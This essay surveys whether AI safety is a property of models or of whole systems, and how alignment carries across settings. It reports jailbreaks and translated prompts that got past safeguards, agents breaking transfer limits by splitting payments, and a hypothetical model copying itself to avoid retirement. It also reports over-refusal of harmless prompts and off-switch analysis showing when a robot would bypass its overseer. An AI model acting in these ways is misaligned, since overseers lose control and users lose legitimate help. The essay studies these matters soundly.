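A better source for the bolder claim is system safety, especially the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson has argued for decades that people confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The jolt of the unfolding legs probably triggered the touchdown sensors. The software then switched off the engines, as it should after a landing, while the craft was still well above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as specified.

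Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies Leveson's ideas to the first International AI Safety Report. That report defined a system as one or more models combined with things like a user interface or content filters, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition of a system leaves out people. If the system ends at the content filter, training the staff, changing their instructions or banning a use no longer looks like a way to make the system safer.

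Dobbe takes from Leveson the lesson that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition has become steadily more accurate, but greater accuracy also makes it more effective for people who want to use it to marginalise particular groups. Airlines rely on AI weather predictions that are sometimes wrong, but flights can still be safe because crews update the forecast with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

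Both examples are sound, but the second works because someone competent usually has enough time to notice a wrong forecast and respond. If a model's error does its damage immediately, or if a model can mislead the people who check it, the rest of the system is much less able to compensate. How much unreliability a system can tolerate therefore depends partly on what kind of errors the model makes, and researchers can only learn that by studying the model.

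Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Safety engineers set a goal for a whole system in a particular use, for example that two aircraft must never come within a certain distance of each other, and then derive what each part has to do. Dobbe argues that a general-purpose model has no particular use, so there is no goal from which to derive its requirements.

Dobbe raises another problem, which Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding functions, and when something goes wrong they tend to add more software instead of rethinking the design. Eventually nobody understands what the program should or should not do. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case, since even the developers of large models can't explain much of what happens inside them. For many safety-critical uses, the brief recommends simpler models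 or other solutions that engineers can analyse.

That is sensible advice for an airline or a hospital. But the oxymoron depends on a demanding sense of "safe". If the word means safe in every use, hardly any general-purpose product qualifies, and a kitchen knife doesn't. Dobbe also allows a more limited judgement about models. Where developers can't rule out unsafe outputs, he writes in the brief, they may be able to show that the outputs are "fundamentally unsafe" and that people should reconsider using the model. This seems to allow for a model so bad that no reasonable arrangement around it would make it safe.

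### The phishing email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that a model often lacks the information it would need to recognize misuse. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind the link, and an attacker has no reason to show either to the model. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

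Disinformation raises the same problem. A propagandist could ask a model that never produces false statements for an accurate summary of a news story, then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

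This argument doesn't depend on the weaknesses of current alignment methods. People often get around a model's refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into answering. Developers might eventually fix those, but an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to get the phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites, to be placed where attackers use a model's output.

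"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" is mainly about misuse, including harmless-looking misuse such as cheating on homework. It argues that its claim applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures, and that it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on it for legal or medical advice. It also names exceptions within misuse. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Reproducing copyrighted text from memory is another exception. The essay expressly says that aligning and testing models is not useless.

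The original version of the essay listed another exception, sexual images of real people who have not consented. A reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone has consented, so this case is like the email. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and corrected the essay. But they added that many developers don't let their models generate any nudes, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

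That correction changes the argument more than they seem to notice. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile, the model doesn't always need the missing information. Whether it should refuse depends on how much good the refusal would prevent. Suppose a fraction *p* of requests of some kind are malicious, answering a malicious request does harm *H*, and answering an honest one is worth *V*. Refusing every such request is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*.

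Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious. If a successful phishing email does 1,000 times as much harm as an honest email does good, the expected harm per request, *pH*, is 0.1*V*. That is well below the value of the honest emails, so the model should keep writing them. Now suppose the requests are for help making a virus more contagious, and a malicious success would do a million times as much harm as an honest answer does good. Then *pH* is 100*V*, and the developer should have the model refuse, even though it can't distinguish the one attacker from the 9,999 honest biologists. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an argument from missing information is weaker for catastrophic risks than for everyday ones.

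There are two objections to this conclusion. First, an attacker might get the same help elsewhere, in which case the refusal prevents little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this point when they ask for estimates of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. Second, it may be impossible to separate the dangerous questions from ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of giving no help. But a developer could reduce the risk without being sure of eliminating it, by refusing a narrow set of the most dangerous questions and leaving most biology alone.

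Some of the missing information is also available to the company that runs the model. Investigators can look together at the hundreds of requests an account may have sent, sometimes after an attack has revealed what they were for. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than building the right judgement into a model. The developer must control access to the model, so this is an advantage of closed models over models anyone can download.

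Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people treat safety as a model property because it is convenient. If it were one, companies could certify a model before release, and courts could hold them liable only when the guarantee failed. If the main defences lie outside the model, it is unclear who should pay for them. They admit that downstream defences put a heavy burden on everyone else, who must, for instance, learn not to trust realistic images. They think developers should bear part of this burden but see no legal tool that would make them. Anyone who argues that safety depends mainly on downstream defences has to address this problem, because the company best able to pay for those defences may then say that they are someone else's responsibility.

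Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), extends the same argument into a general outlook on AI. It treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than as a new species, though the tool may be as important as electricity or the internet. The essay uses the phishing example again and argues that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. It prefers policies that help society withstand attacks and accidents to policies that try to stop capabilities from spreading. It calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it considers.

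In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a sufficiently strong general AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that safety lies mostly outside the model therefore depends partly on how capable they expect models to become.

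The missing-information argument depends on a model not knowing what its user is planning, so it wouldn't cover a model that itself tended to deceive its users.

### O'Keefe's reply and a faulty battery

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with many of their points, and by "model property" he means that some safety interventions make sense on the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. Choosing the best point to intervene takes skill and careful thought in each case, and he considers blanket statements that exclude either level unhelpful.

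O'Keefe's reply is reasonable, but it is about where to work on safety, while Narayanan and Kapoor's title is about what safety is. Both could be right, since changing one part of a system can improve a property of the whole.

O'Keefe's point can even turn a lack of information about the context into a reason to intervene on the component. Natural gas has almost no smell, and a gas company doesn't know which kitchen will have a leak, so it adds a strong odour to all the gas it supplies. This works because the odour barely inconveniences ordinary users. The same is true of a model's refusal to make nudes, but not of a refusal to write emails, which would get in the way of ordinary use.

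None of this yet answers Leveson's stronger claim, as Dobbe reports it, that statements about the safety of software are meaningless without its context. The batteries in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 are a useful test of that claim. Samsung recalled the phone in 2016 because some of the phones caught fire, then tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries. Batteries failed even when tested outside a phone, and the company concluded that defects in the batteries were to blame.

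Context still matters a lot for such a battery. A fire that would be a nuisance in a steel cabinet could kill everyone on board if it started in an aircraft cabin. An organisational study might also explain why the factory's inspections missed the defects, much as Oakland's budget explained why nobody had strengthened the highway. But "this battery is liable to catch fire" is a meaningful claim, and a reason to recall the battery without first listing where people might use it.

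A critic could fairly say that this claim still includes a context, since it assumes that people will charge the battery and carry it around. A battery that nobody charges may never burn. But "context" then covers nearly every ordinary use, so nobody has to study a particular one to make the claim. The critic has shown that a safety claim needs some assumptions about use, but not that those assumptions have to be narrow.

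Calling a component safe also takes more evidence than calling it dangerous. An engineer who calls it safe without qualification has to show that it does no serious harm in any realistic use, whereas calling it dangerous only requires showing that it would do serious harm in many of those uses unless someone took special precautions. Dobbe may therefore be right that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe, but a laboratory could still have good grounds to call one dangerous.

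The AI equivalent of the faulty battery would be a dangerous capability or tendency that people can attribute to a model across many settings. The battery example shows that such a model-level property is possible in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether any model has one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations rely on properties of the model itself. They want red teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model do harm, to give early warning of new abilities. Their example is a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by gathering information about a target, writing the phishing email, taking over the account, stealing data and hiding the traces. Such a warning is useful because it gives information about what the model can do before anyone knows who will use it or where.

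### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 that automated attack was something to watch for, and models have become much better at hacking since then. Narayanan and Kapoor had also cited an analysis that concluded open models added little cybersecurity risk by helping people find vulnerabilities automatically. That judgement was about the models of the time, and applying it to current models would require new tests.

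Their premise about biology is also out of date. They wrote that information about making pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the weapon. Those steps are still hard. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers who added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A model that can help someone fix a failed experiment offers more than a search engine does, so we can no longer safely assume that models only provide facts anyone could look up.

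Neither change refutes the argument about phishing. A phishing email still looks like an ordinary email, however capable the model that writes it, and scanners still have to catch it. More capable models raise the harm *H* from a malicious request, which strengthens the case for refusing some requests. They may also raise the value *V* of honest requests, because a security researcher repairing a flaw benefits from the same skill as an attacker.

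The information available to models has changed too. In their 2024 argument, Narayanan and Kapoor pictured someone who asks a model for a piece of text and then uses it elsewhere. An AI agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has nearly all the context they said a model would lack. A careful attacker can still divide the job among several agents or accounts so that each handles only a part that looks innocent.

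## Does alignment achieved in one setting carry over to another?

People may use the same language model to answer a schoolchild's question in Swahili, draft a lawyer's letter and move money between bank accounts. The portability trap is therefore hard to avoid in alignment, since what works in one of these settings may fail in another.

The behaviour, the target (what counts as good conduct) and the test evidence can each fail to carry over. Suppose a developer trains a model not to give out customers' records in chat. Once a company connects it to a database, the model might start sending records to anyone who asks, which would be a failure of behaviour. In a clinic, the person asking might be the patient's own doctor, so the target would be different and refusing would be a mistake. The developer's test results might be accurate for chat but be no guide to how often either mistake happens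 elsewhere.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Test evidence can mislead even if the behaviour and the target stay the same. For example, a model might make a harmful error in 0.1% of chat requests and 5% of agent tasks, where it uses software tools. The developer might test it mostly on chat, while customers use it mostly as an agent.

| | Error rate | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
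| Chat | 0.1% | 95% | 40% |
| Agent tasks | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | | about 0.35% | about 3% |

In 100,000 uses, customers would see about 3,000 errors, when they would expect about 350 from the test results. The developer can correct the estimate without changing the model by publishing the two error rates separately, so that customers can weight them by their own mix of tasks. But this requires a good measurement of the error rate on agent tasks. In a test of 1,000 items, only 50 would be agent tasks, and a model that fails 5% of such tasks would pass all 50 about once in 13 tries.

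Reweighting assumes that the same answer is right in every setting. Suppose an assistant that helps with correspondence learns from its user's notes that an adult has hurt a child. In many countries the law requires a teacher to report this, but the adult's defence lawyer usually has to keep the confession secret. If 70% of the users are teachers and 30% are lawyers, an assistant that always recommends reporting is wrong 30% of the time, and one that always recommends silence, 70%. Knowing the mix only helps the developer choose the rule that is wrong less often, and to do better the assistant has to tell which users are teachers and which are lawyers.

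A test's answer key can also fail to carry over from one setting to another. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a case from a joint exercise by government AI institutes. One prompt on copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". Canadian reviewers pointed out that Eliot died in 1965 and that Canadian copyright in the poem expired at the start of 2016. In Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A model that helps someone republish it should therefore pass in Canada and fail in Britain. If both countries use the same answer key, one of them will mark the response wrongly, and changing how much each mark counts won't correct that error.

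### From chat to action

The 0.1% and 5% above are hypothetical, but experiments have found gaps in the same direction. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each request to five open models twice, once as a plain chat message and once with tools available, such as tools for wiring money or changing a student's grade. They then used fixed rules to check the models' tool calls for 20 forbidden actions.

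| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama would look equally safe in a chat test, but with tools Qwen failed more than twice as often as Llama. Command R's low failure rate makes it look safer than it is, because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is also imperfect because the versions with tools mention the tools, so the wording changed along with what the model could do.

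Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Part of the explanation therefore lies inside the model, and researchers can study that part without knowing who the customer will be.

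A model can also break a rule when nobody is trying to misuse it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. Two older open models handled routine requests in 1,500 runs. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rules, and Mistral 7B did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. With a transfer tool, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral did so in none of the plain requests but 76% of the ambiguous ones. In one example, the model refused in chat to move $2,000, but as an agent it sent two payments of $1,000. When the request sounded like an emergency, however, Mistral's rate was 18% with or without tools.

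More capable models have the problem too. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the harmful request in their final message. Even with standing instructions to check that an action was authorised, they did this 219 times in roughly 4,500 attempts at misuse. The benchmark usually counts looking up protected data as a violation, even if the model does not reveal the data. That is strict but reasonable, since a hospital clerk who reads a neighbour's file has broken the rules even if the clerk tells no one.

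A model's answers in chat may be a poor guide to how it acts. Many tests of a model's values work like a questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, imagine one that tells a model it has read an email saying it will be retired tomorrow, and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful message about an upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement. The questionnaire is good evidence only if the model's answers predict what it does once software gives it tools and memory, and if that behaviour holds across real situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young offer evidence against the first assumption, which they call preliminary.

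They make the same argument about alignment training, in which raters mostly compare short text answers. They cite an experiment where such training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Narrow training can also change a model's conduct broadly, though. Developers can train models as agents instead, which should help. But other companies will build their own software around a model, and its developer can't train it on all of that software in advance.

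*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and calls the transfer of refusal training to agents a "category error", the same charge that Selbst and colleagues made about fair algorithms. It argues that an agent does harm when it uses more authority than its user granted, and that the text the model sees doesn't show how much authority the user granted. Safety would then have to come from limits on what the agent can access, not from its weights. Such limits are a good idea, but missing information doesn't explain the bank experiment, where the models broke a $1,000 limit that was in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues also found that models with the same tools and instructions behaved quite differently, which counts against the claim that training can't matter.

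### From English to other languages

In 2023, researchers translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the share of prompts getting past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

The best models have improved a lot since then. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on 670 English prompts with scores on a full set of 2,680 prompts in English and three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on the full set on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. These figures understate the gap between English and the other languages, because a quarter of the full set is English. Flash must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three. A harder test might also reveal differences between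 languages in the models with perfect scores. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that safe behaviour can carry over, at least between these languages and on these prompts.

Models aren't always safest in English. The government exercise that Vij and colleagues describe tested two open models in ten languages. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, staying within about 10–15% of their English results. On privacy, though, they did worse in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and found no joint exercise published after a third one in July 2025. The February results are therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for judging current models.

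A low rate of harmful answers may only mean that the model didn't understand the question. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked this by asking models to summarise the harmful goal in English. Four small models succeeded for 99% of the English requests but only 10–48% of those in four languages with less training data. Their rate of harmful behaviour fell from 64% in English to 53% in those languages. A developer who saw only the drop in harmful behaviour might conclude that the models were safer in those languages, but the apparent safety could disappear if a later version understood them better. In the larger models, most of the harmless answers were real refusals.

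Models can also refuse too much. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A user whose harmless prompts are refused that often has reason to say the model isn't working, even if it never produces anything dangerous.

We learn more about language than about culture from most of these studies. When researchers translate a prompt but keep the answer key, they test whether the model's behaviour carries over and assume that the same answers are still right. Reviewers in the government exercise noticed some of what this approach misses. For example, the models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, whose speakers would find them impolite. An AI judge also disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, so automated marking still requires someone with local knowledge.

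### Which standard should carry over?

The best-known target for an assistant is to be helpful, harmless and honest, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021. This target mentions no profession, country or culture. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that many adopted this target by default, 79% didn't define values, and 91% didn't name a group whose values the model should follow. The target was common in the sample partly because the review started from four papers, including the 2021 proposal, and collected others that cited them. This sampling method doesn't as easily explain why so few papers named a group. One that did was the paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, which said the model reflected mostly the preferences of its labellers and researchers.

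An alignment target that doesn't specify a setting isn't necessarily a mistake. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes values, which are general priorities such as equality, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a particular role and setting, such as disclosing one's sources. Honesty and harmlessness may hold everywhere as values but require different conduct in different settings. The teacher's assistant and the lawyer's assistant can both be honest and harmless although they give opposite advice. A developer falls into the portability trap by treating what raters found harmless in a chat window as the definition of harmlessness in every setting.

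The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a more precise target for privacy. It describes a flow of information by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. The flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but sending the same results to the patient's employer would be a violation, though only the recipient has changed. Testers can vary these elements. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, describes a test of agents on 12 routine office and web tasks. One risk in the test was that an agent would overlook who its audience was.

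Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to conduct in general. They say that appropriate conduct depends on the situation, people's identities and roles, and culture, and that communities maintain their norms by approving and disapproving of what people do. They imagine a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing, that run on the same model. The model has the same abilities in both apps, but the user's choice of app changes which jokes they could reasonably complain about. A single standard for both would give a "lowest common denominator" model that pleases nobody. They propose letting communities customise their own AI systems, within limits set by companies and governments.

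The limits matter because a community may approve of something terrible, such as slavery, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. They are more sceptical about goals that everyone supposedly shares. They argue that even preventing AI from killing everyone is controversial, because people disagree about whether to spend money on it now. But that disagreement is about priorities and probabilities. It doesn't suggest that killing everyone would be appropriate in some country or profession, so at least this part of the target does carry over.

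Developers' documents now combine general judgement with fixed limits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Under it, Claude should imagine the whole range of people who might send a message in a given context and choose the response that would be best across all of them. This is similar to the earlier calculation about whether to refuse a type of request. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users, and it separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that others may change. Both documents describe how a developer wants its models to behave and aren't evidence that the models behave that way.

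In some tests, whether a response passes now depends on the situation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third government exercise, in which an agent passed if it refused to help a user commit fraud. If the user's task was ordinary but a file contained a malicious instruction, the agent failed if it refused the whole task. To pass, it had to ignore the instruction or refuse only that part.

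### How well can a model read its setting?

A defender of general models can point out that the portability trap was a criticism of much simpler software. A pretrial score with nine factors has no input for a county's customs, while a language model can take them in as ordinary text. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. In 2016 researchers thought such a rule would be hard to specify. A language model can already infer that someone probably wants the phone back, and its user can tell it to act like a human janitor.

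This is a strong reply, and the experiments partly support it. In Gupta and colleagues' test, adding explicit safety reminders to the standing instructions, without retraining the models, cut the rate of unsafe calls after a refusal in chat from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. But this sensitivity to instructions also makes a model's safety depend on how carefully each customer writes them. When the instructions encouraged tool use, Mistral's rate rose from 25% to 49%. Among the leading models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, the wording of the instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

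Reading a setting well also means ignoring what doesn't matter. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents handle harmful requests more safely after 5 to 10 routine tasks than at the start of a session. The routine tasks don't indicate whether the next request is harmful, so an agent that read context well would respond the same way in both cases. Agents also struggle with ambiguous tasks. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which measures agents' abilities in several languages, every agent did worst on these tasks, although the best models adapted to changes almost as well in other languages as in English. An agent that doesn't know which country's rules apply faces this kind of task.

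Sometimes the setting isn't in the text, as with the phishing email. A model can't tell from a request in Cantonese whether the writer lives in Hong Kong or Toronto, which it would need to know to answer the question about Eliot. It could ask, but users can lie, and an assistant offers little protection if it believes everyone who claims to be a lawyer.

Even a model that perfectly identified the norms of every setting would still need a rule for when to follow them. In an office where managers routinely pass over women for promotion, such a model would correctly predict that its users expect a shortlist favoring men. It would need a standard from outside that office to refuse to produce one.

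## What is lost when goals and corrigibility are put into mathematics?

To train a model or prove anything about one, researchers have to write down what people want in a form a computer can use, usually numbers. The formalism trap is to treat those numbers as everything people meant. Selbst and colleagues objected that formulas for fairness leave out procedure, context and room for dispute. The same may be true of two formal models from alignment research, one that turns people's choices between answers into a reward and one used to work out when a machine would let a person switch it off.

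### A dispute that looks like a mild preference

Developers usually fit a reward model with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

Dividing the chance of picking A by the chance of picking B and taking the logarithm gives *r*(A) − *r*(B), so the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. If 60% of choices favour A and 40% favour B, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This is small compared with a gap of 3, which would mean that raters picked A about 95% of the time.

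Two very different groups of raters could give the reward model the same 0.41. In one group, everybody finds the answers nearly equal and picks A six times out of ten. In the other, 60 people out of 100 always pick A and 40 always pick B, perhaps because the question is about euthanasia. The first group would barely notice if the assistant gave B. In the second, either answer would disappoint many people, and the developer might prefer an assistant that set out both views.

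*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts the poorer ones a lot.

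Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users each gain 1 unit from seeing something else, and 20% each gain 20 units from hearing about the grant. Mentioning the grant is better by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user on average. But if everyone picks what they prefer, the grant loses 80 to 20, and the reward model learns to score it about 1.39 lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule, the Borda count, even if nobody intended to hold a vote. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers, so adding an answer that nobody ranks first can change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons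 with C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward. Without C, A would have won. A would also win if the majority lied and ranked B last.

Real raters are less decisive than this. They tend to waver when they care little, so the percentages partly reflect how much the choice matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how useful that information is. They assume that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and makes noisy choices based on those utilities.

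Suppose 70% of users get a utility of 0.2 from A and nothing from B, while 30% get nothing from A and 1 from B. If choices are fairly sensitive to utility (β = 5 in their notation), users in the larger group pick A 73% of the time, and users in the smaller group pick B more than 99% of the time. Overall, A wins 51.4% of comparisons. Training therefore favours A, although B would give users more than twice as much utility on average, 0.30 against 0.14. But the same 51.4% could come from a population in which everyone liked A better by about 0.01, and then A would be the right choice. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can fully avoid this problem if each user makes only one comparison. At β = 5, every method has some population for which it achieves no more than about 40% of the best possible average utility.

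Asking raters to rank three or more answers would help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that such rankings are needed to learn the mix of preferences in a varied group, because choices between two answers can't reveal it. Developers would also have to record which rater gave which ranking. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few datasets with several raters per item keep each rater's labels. In the data it analyses, the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so for about half the items the "majority" view depends on a convention for breaking ties.

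### Can a number represent one person's values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward can misrepresent even a single person. They call the dominant approach to alignment preferentist. It assumes that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned AI should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. Smart and colleagues found these assumptions in most of the alignment papers they reviewed, with 82% using preferences to stand in for values and 87% using some form of utility maximisation.

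A utility function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. But someone deciding between nursing and music may find neither career better, even though they aren't exactly equal. If they were, an extra £100 a year for nurses would make nursing the better choice, and usually it wouldn't. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) call such options "on a par", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. They argue that developers face such choices too, and that these choices are political because the people affected have different interests and unequal power.

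Dobbe and colleagues call a standard indeterminate, rather than uncertain, when people haven't yet agreed what it should be. Watching how people behave can't settle the matter, as with the teachers and parents who disagree about a school's values. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to treat dissent as a sign that the specification may need to change. A Bradley-Terry reward obscures that dissent, because a minority's consistent objection shrinks the gap between two scores just as random inattention would. But some apparent disagreement is inattention, so developers would also be wrong to treat every stray click as dissent.

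Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target of alignment with standards that suit the AI's role and that the people affected have agreed on. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but not of whether a developer should offer the model. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. To judge harm, a developer could choose raters from the groups most likely to suffer it.

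They don't reject reward learning altogether. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check maths homework, they readily trade one consideration against another, so a single score does little damage. They also point out that raters seldom report what they want for themselves, and instead judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. Developers therefore already train models towards standards, even though they describe the method as learning preferences.

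That reply weakens the critique somewhat, but it makes the 60/40 split more troubling. A compromise is often reasonable when people differ in taste. But when judges disagree about what a law means, the majority gives reasons, the minority can publish a dissent, and the losing side may be able to appeal. A reward model reduces the split to the number 0.41 and discards the reasons, so the people on the losing side have no argument to respond to.

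### When would a machine leave its off switch alone?

Learned rewards will often be wrong, so people need to be able to stop a machine that acts on them. But a machine with almost any goal would achieve less of it if it were switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would still not disable its off switch.

In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure whether a planned action would be good for her. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

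Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by keeping the off switch because it gains information from her decision.

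Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4, and the robot then does better by bypassing her. The threshold equals the robot's chance of being wrong. If the robot's confidence is *p*, where *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so it should wait only while *e* is no more than 1 − *p*. At 99% confidence, an overseer who errs 2% of the time is no longer worth waiting for. A robot that was certain would bypass any overseer who ever made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that has to estimate the human's preferences from what she communicates. If she is less than fully rational, the robot will keep the off switch only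 if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines with accurate uncertainty about their goals, because a machine with too little uncertainty is hard to correct and one with too much is useless. They also accept that a machine should sometimes deny a person access to its off switch. For example, an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let the child turn it off.

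### Who holds the switch?

Few people would object to the rule about the toddler, but it makes the human's authority depend on whether the robot believes she is a good source of information. People often have a right to stop things on other grounds. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right more often, and a judge may order a factory to close even if its engineers know more chemistry. A machine that followed the game's rule would respect the patient's refusal only while it expected the patient to be wrong less often than it would be.

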